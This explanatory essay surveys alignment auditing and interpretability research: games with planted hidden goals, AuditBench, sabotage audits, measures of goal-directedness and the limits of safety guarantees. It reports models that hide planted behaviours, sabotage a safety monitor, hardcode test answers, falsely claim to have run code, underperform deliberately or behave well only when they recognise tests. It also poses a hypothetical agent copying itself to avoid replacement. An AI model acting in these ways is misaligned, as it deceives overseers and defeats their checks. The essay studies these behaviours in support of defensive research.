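Researchers can run AI agents on the same game as often as they like, with each run starting afresh. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea. When another agent pooled the findings of many agents, the win rate rose to 42%. The developers had used this game to improve their agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

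Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both important. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the SAE helped only if its own training text included the false Oxford documents. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so a feature that activates on a chocolate recipe could lead the agent to a document about reward models. The SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data.

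In a real audit, the training data that reveals a hidden motive might be very rare, or no particular data might be responsible for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an SAE and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, using only general text. They gave these tools to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12–15% of runs with the natural language autoencoder and in under 3% with other tools, including SAEs.

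In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The descriptions helped agents work out what the model's odd habits had in common, but didn't help them find many more of those habits.

An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have a harder time than the researchers, who read activations at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it.

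Agents did well without the autoencoder when they could search the documents from the first stage of training. A search for "reward model" found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the later stage and mostly looked there.

### What the Jacobian lens showed

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the Jacobian lens to a model with the same hidden goal. This lens lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" The lens showed neither word in a comparison model without the planted goal. The older logit lens did not show either word in the model that had the goal.

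The researchers knew to look for "reward" and "bias" on the list. An auditor without a matching clean model might not have noticed them, because most of the other words were ordinary ones for the start of a reply, such as "chat" and "assistant".

The second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers made its reply begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. When asked for a program to check credit card numbers, the model produced a lens list that included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while a clean model's list included "code" and "request". Such words already appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may therefore partly reflect those documents, and they don't show on their own that the model will cheat.

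### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools on more than one or two planted flaws. The team made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

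An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
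| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the audited model continues raw text instead of answering as a chatbot. The helper model writes many varied prompts and collects the results. Without a helper, the three black-box tools in the table did no better than ordinary chat, partly because agents often did not use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

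One of these tools makes a model write the user's messages. The model that favours Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how it treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the internal tools helped the agent find it.

Internal tools helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with the weaker method against confessing, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models trained with the stronger method. The agent detected one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs, up from 1, but in 15 with text completion and a helper.

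A tool can also find good evidence that the agent fails to use. One model writes the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problem. SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Models steered towards honesty reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent uses a tool as well as what the tool can reveal, so the tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

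A newer steering tool does much better. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), it found 83–91% of the hidden behaviours in models trained on documents, compared with 42–44% without steering. Text completion with a helper had done about as well on the same groups of models, at 83–87%. These models are the easiest in the benchmark to audit, so the result doesn't show how the tool would do on the harder ones.

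Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own behaviour. Agents using this adapter succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for their best tool, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. On a copy of the model that exploits reward models, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never the aim behind them, which would count as a loss under the rules of the original game.

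### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. They usually come from brief extra training on a narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small part of the model that is relatively easy to interpret. The planting method can also make a particular tool work better. Text completion works especially well on models that learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because it has them produce text like their training data.

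In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, whereas a model that developed a flaw by accident may have no tendency to hide it. A planted flaw can also be so weak that the model hardly shows it, in which case an auditor who finds nothing may not have missed much. For the experiments in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) selected seven of the smaller AuditBench models according to how clearly each showed its intended behaviour.

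Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing tools on flaws that arose by accident. Kane and colleagues used two such flaws. Gemma 3 27B expresses distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. The researchers' method trains a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already tends towards the behaviour should need fewer changes to show it everywhere.

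When only 5% of these weights could change, Qwen's false claims about running code reached 64% of the level seen after unrestricted training, while angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs reached 0%. This matches an earlier large search, which found prompts that trigger the false claims but none that trigger the other two behaviours. The method therefore works on at least some flaws that nobody planted. But it requires examples of the behaviour an auditor suspects, and Kane and colleagues did not establish how often it misses flaws or produces false positives.

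### How often audits accuse a clean model

AuditBench doesn't measure how often the agent reports a flaw that isn't there. The agent makes ten guesses about every model, and wrong guesses don't lower its score. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and include the planted one 71% of the time without looking at the model. The same procedure would wrongly attribute ten behaviours to a model with no planted flaw.

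In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test of Anthropic's own audit on five models, three that had learned to sabotage the company's work and two that had not. An automated tool tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to review the results. In one conversation, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor stopped the crashes by making the monitor detect nothing.

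The researcher judged all five models correctly, rating each saboteur more than 97% likely to be one and each clean model less than 50% likely. The clean models still looked somewhat suspicious, and one of them had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor.

Five models are too few to give reliable error rates. An auditor who wrongly accused 78% of clean models would still clear the two clean models here about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05), and one who caught only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also made no special effort to hide. Even so, the automated tool's overall report and average scores identified only one of them. Its summaries of individual conversations usually flagged the sabotage, but those summaries were lost among thousands of others.

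The introspection adapter gives false positives more often. On the unmodified base model, it frequently reports behaviours from its own training examples. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on two models from a UK AI Security Institute game in which ten detection methods had failed to reliably identify models that deliberately underperform. The adapter described such behaviour in 33.0% of its replies about these two models, but also in 15.8% of its replies about AuditBench models that don't deliberately underperform. If one model in 100 deliberately underperforms, one such reply raises the probability from 1% to only about 2%. A high rate over many replies is better evidence if the auditor knows the usual rate for clean models.

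### What a clean result would mean

Suppose that a share q of models has a serious flaw, that an audit finds the flaw with probability d, and that it wrongly accuses a clean model with probability f. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model is flawed is

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)).

The table assumes that 10% of models are flawed and that the audit never accuses a clean one.

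| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Best tool in *AuditBench* | 4.5% |
| 22% | Average tool on the hardest *AuditBench* models | 8.0% |
| 13% | A single agent in the reward-model game | 8.8% |

At the lower detection rates, a clean result hardly changes the probability of a flaw. False accusations would make a clean result even less informative. With a detection rate of 58% and a false accusation rate of 30%, the probability of a flaw after a clean result would be 6.3%.

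These figures also depend on the assumption that audits detect unknown flaws as often as planted ones, which nobody has measured. In most of these games, the auditor knows there is something to find and so has a reason to keep looking. Someone auditing an ordinary model has to decide when to stop, and the model may recognise the audit and behave well only while it lasts. Treutlein and colleagues conclude from their test only that Anthropic's audit would probably detect a current Claude model openly trying to sabotage the company.

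## From explaining parts to guaranteeing goals

An audit that finds nothing makes a harmful goal less likely. A guarantee would go further and establish that a model has no such goal, or never acts on one, for every input in a stated range. To get there by explaining features, neurons and circuits, researchers would have to:

1. define what it means for the model to have the goal
2. search the whole network, including the parts that current tools leave unexplained
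3. work out what the parts do in combination
4. show that the result holds for inputs nobody has tried
5. do all this in an argument short enough to check.

### What it means for a network to have a goal

Suppose a company trains an assistant to be helpful by reinforcing the replies that users rate highly. The assistant may end up aiming to help people or to get high ratings. Both aims lead to the same reply for most requests, but to different replies when a user would rather hear flattery than the truth.

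On one view, the assistant has the ratings goal if its network stores that goal in some form. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that finding a concept inside a network is not enough to show that the network has a goal. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete statement could be a goal, a belief or an assumption made for the sake of argument. A feature for high ratings might be active because the assistant is aiming for them, expects them or is answering a question about restaurant reviews.

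Chalmers wants researchers to work towards thought logging, or listing a model's goals and beliefs over time. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, an 80% probability that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. Probes combined with interventions have identified some beliefs of this kind, such as which pieces a model represents as being on a game board. But Chalmers notes that a widely used method for locating facts in a network does not currently apply to goals.

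A state counts as a goal partly because of how it affects behaviour. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring it about were the system's beliefs true, so researchers can't recognise a stored goal without also looking at behaviour. A goal can also be inactive, and Chalmers places active states in a network's activations and inactive ones in its weights. A perfect log of the activations in a million conversations could therefore miss a goal that was inactive in all of them.

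Other researchers start from behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities on a task:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model that stacks blocks would build a tower 20 cm high by acting at random and 60 cm high by making full use of its abilities. If its tower is 50 cm high, it scores (50 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by using them fully. The score therefore separates a lack of skill from a lack of commitment to the task, but only for tasks that researchers chose. A model could score 1 at stacking blocks and still have other goals.

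Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural and internal evidence. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through small mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to its performance. But when they added a key to mazes with no door to unlock, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. This could reflect a second goal, a habit learned from games in which keys are useful, or a misunderstanding of the task.

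Arghal and colleagues used probes to find that the model represented its own position and the goal's only approximately, and that its moves broadly fitted this rough map. This internal evidence can explain mistakes. A step away from the goal, which looks aimless on the real map, makes sense if the model's map puts the goal in that direction.

A third definition, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps predict its choices. Suppose a mouse in a maze turns towards some cheese at 90% of two-way junctions. A random guess gives every turn a probability of 0.5. The best prediction based on a cheese goal gives 0.9 to turns towards the cheese and 0.1 to the others. The average improvement, in bits, is

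0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53.

A mouse that always turns towards the cheese would score 1, and one that wanders at random would score 0.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) objects that such measures depend on how researchers describe the goal. Wanting this piece of cheese, wanting any cheese and wanting food all predict the same turns. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong, since a maze with bread at one end and cheese at the other would help distinguish wanting cheese from wanting food. But researchers can always think of another goal that fits everything observed so far, so tests can rule out particular goals but can't establish which one is right.

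Safety depends on what a model would do in situations that testers can't stage. Finding a stored goal could help researchers predict that behavior. To guarantee safety, they would also have to show that nothing else in the network could produce harmful behavior.

### Showing that a goal is absent

As with a hidden trigger, failing to find a harmful goal is reassuring only if the search would have found one that existed. In his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda asks how researchers would know they hadn't missed a mechanism for deception, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

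The proofs about small networks avoid this problem. For a large model, the closest substitute is a search with a known detection rate, which researchers have measured mostly on planted goals. If researchers could explain the whole network, they would not need a detection rate, because there would be no unexplained part where they could have missed a goal.

### What the explanation leaves out

A complete account is a long way off. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the features cover at most about 3% of the concepts. According to Hyperdimensional, Chris Olah has said that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

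A commenter on Nanda's essay suggests avoiding this problem by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the 0.1% that might contain the deception. The reduced model might be capable enough to help study the rest. Researchers would not need to prove anything about the original model, but they would still need to be right about the part they kept.

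Other participants doubt that they would be. One says that existing explanations account for no more than 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they try to explain. Another points out that a feature's exact value can carry information that its label leaves out. Suppose a feature labelled "Texas" usually has a value of about 4, and a later neuron computes max(0, 100 × (value − 4.1)). The neuron outputs 0 when the feature's value is 4.05 and 3 when it is 4.13. Someone who knew only that "Texas" was active would miss this signal, even though the feature counts as understood.

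### Harmless parts that combine

Even a correct explanation of each part may not show what the parts do together. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives an example from an image classifier, where an early neuron that detects curves feeds into a later one. The weights between the two neurons don't guarantee that a curve will activate the later one, because another neuron might cancel the effect.

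A harmful plan can also consist of ordinary parts. An AI agent that maintains computers may need information about how to copy files, how to log in to a backup server and when a newer model will replace it. Together, these pieces of information are enough for it to copy itself to the server before it is replaced.

Researchers can study some interactions with attribution graphs, but the number of possible combinations makes this difficult. The 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder form about 450 trillion pairs. Only about 235 features were active at each token, which leaves about 27,500 pairs per token, so checking the combinations that occur in a recorded conversation is much more manageable. But this doesn't cover combinations that first occur in a later conversation.

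Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think this is a reason to take a different approach. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty. Researchers then don't have to add up millions of parts, but they still have to choose the trait and check that the pattern matches it. Probes for lying, which also read such patterns, have missed whole kinds of lies.

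A guarantee about a network also wouldn't cover the tools connected to it. Barez and colleagues note that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through external tools, such as online search.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

An explanation that works on the inputs researchers tested may fail on others. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that short explanations are especially likely to fail in unusual cases, because much of a model's complexity exists to handle exceptions. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so a one-paragraph explanation must leave out nearly all of that detail. They cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers took months to find a group of neurons involved in one task. Those neurons performed less well when the task's format changed slightly.

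Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, draws the opposite lesson in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that someone who understands why a safety method works has a better idea of when it might stop working, and compares relying on a method without understanding it to fixing software by changing settings that seem relevant until the bug goes away.

This is a good argument for seeking explanations that hold beyond the original tests, but such explanations may not always exist. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay asks whether researchers might find a valid explanation for each small region of the possible inputs but no single explanation for all of them. If so, they would also have to show that the regions they had explained together covered every possible input.

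### Proofs that grow too long

To cover every input in a region, researchers need a proof or something close to one. In the compact proofs about small networks, worst-case errors soon added up. In an example from Topos Institute slides (2024), the exact value of one quantity is about 1.8, but a shortcut that bounds it one multiplication at a time gives a limit of about 97, or 54 times the exact value. A large model performs thousands of such multiplications.

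One response is to estimate how errors usually combine instead of assuming the worst, although ARC has not yet managed this for its network with 432 weights. Another is to prove something about the network's outputs without explaining the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems with three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification. The resulting guarantee may be absolute, or it may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

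For example, suppose an AI recommends insulin doses, and the specification requires a patient's blood sugar to stay at or above 4 units. The current level is 8, and the world model predicts that a dose will lower it by 2 to 3 units. The verifier subtracts the larger drop, gets 5, and approves the dose. If the prediction is right, this protects the patient from low blood sugar, whatever goal led the AI to recommend the dose.

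The world model is then the hard part, because it has to cover every possible effect relevant to the specification. That is difficult when modeling blood sugar and much harder for a general-purpose assistant. Nobody has a comparable model of how a chatbot's advice will affect someone's life, or a mathematical definition of what counts as manipulating them.

### What interpretability should aim for

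Researchers disagree about how far interpretability can get despite these obstacles. In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan in medicine.

2027 is only weeks away, and the published audits don't show that Anthropic has reached its goal. The best tool in *AuditBench* missed the planted behaviour in many runs, and it didn't use the model's internals. Nobody knows the detection rate for most kinds of flaw that arise by accident. Amodei's longer-term bet runs until at least 2030, so it is too early to judge that one.

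Nanda used to see interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, which he tentatively defines as having a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Barring major breakthroughs, he now expects neither internal nor black-box methods to provide such safeguards against AI far more capable than people. He would combine the two approaches, because methods that fail for different reasons can catch more problems together. For example, if a behavioural audit misses 40% of harmful models and an internal audit misses 70%, only 28% get past both when the failures are independent. But 40% still get past both if the internal audit catches only models that the behavioural audit also catches.

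His forecast doesn't cover what huge numbers of AI researchers might achieve. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons, but Barez and colleagues warn that an AI labelling millions of features can repeat the same mistake throughout. They suggest that people check a random sample, such as 5%. For 30 million features, that would be 1.5 million labels. Checking them at a minute each would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work.

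Nanda's team has changed its aims accordingly. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda (2025) also presented the decision in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and measured progress partly by how accurately they reconstructed activations, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. It now tests its ideas on tasks with measurable results, such as finding a planted goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

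Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, but thinks the field should still pursue full understanding. As evidence of progress, Gao cites models that OpenAI trained from scratch to have simpler circuits. These models need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as GPT-2's choice of a name. GPT-2's circuit for that task had 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. The researchers also tested the new circuits more strictly, by replacing everything outside them with averages over all kinds of text instead of over similar sentences. Gao expects that researchers can extend the approach to existing models, but the results so far come from models built to be easier to interpret.

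A commenter on Gao's essay objects that answering a question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it, which involves more detail than anyone can hold in mind. If Gao would accept strong but incomplete arguments, the commenter sees little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one. The two approaches still favour different experiments. Google DeepMind would judge a new method by whether it helps with a task, while Gao would also value a more exact explanation that has no immediate use.

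Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field to get fewer resources because they consider its returns so far "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) answers several doubts of this kind. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and he lists cases in which studying a network's internals led to better models. But he concedes that he has no success story for safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without tracing a circuit.

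### Internal evidence in release decisions

Potts made that concession in August 2025, and Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon provided a better example. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found a misbehaviour rate of 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model was recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

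The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. This supports Google DeepMind's preference for simple methods. The method is also fairly close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, since it changes one broad pattern without explaining the parts. Google DeepMind cautions that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention revealed misbehaviour that test awareness was suppressing or caused some of it.

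Such results can contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might argue that a model's good test scores don't depend on its recognising the tests. Evidence from inside the network can support or undermine that claim even if most of the network remains unexplained. Showing that the model has no harmful goals would require a much longer argument, from explanations of its parts to a guarantee about its goals.

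Anthropic continued to use evidence from inside its models in 2026. It used steering when it audited Opus 4.6, and descriptions of internal states when it investigated a rule violation by Mythos Preview. In both cases, the evidence helped researchers interpret behaviour they had already observed. It is much less clear how much such evidence affects a company's decision about whether to release a model.

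Outside assessors also need to observe what models do. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, examines how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning that models write out.

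Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of releasing a model, he would for now rely mainly on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects this kind of testing to become less dependable as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.
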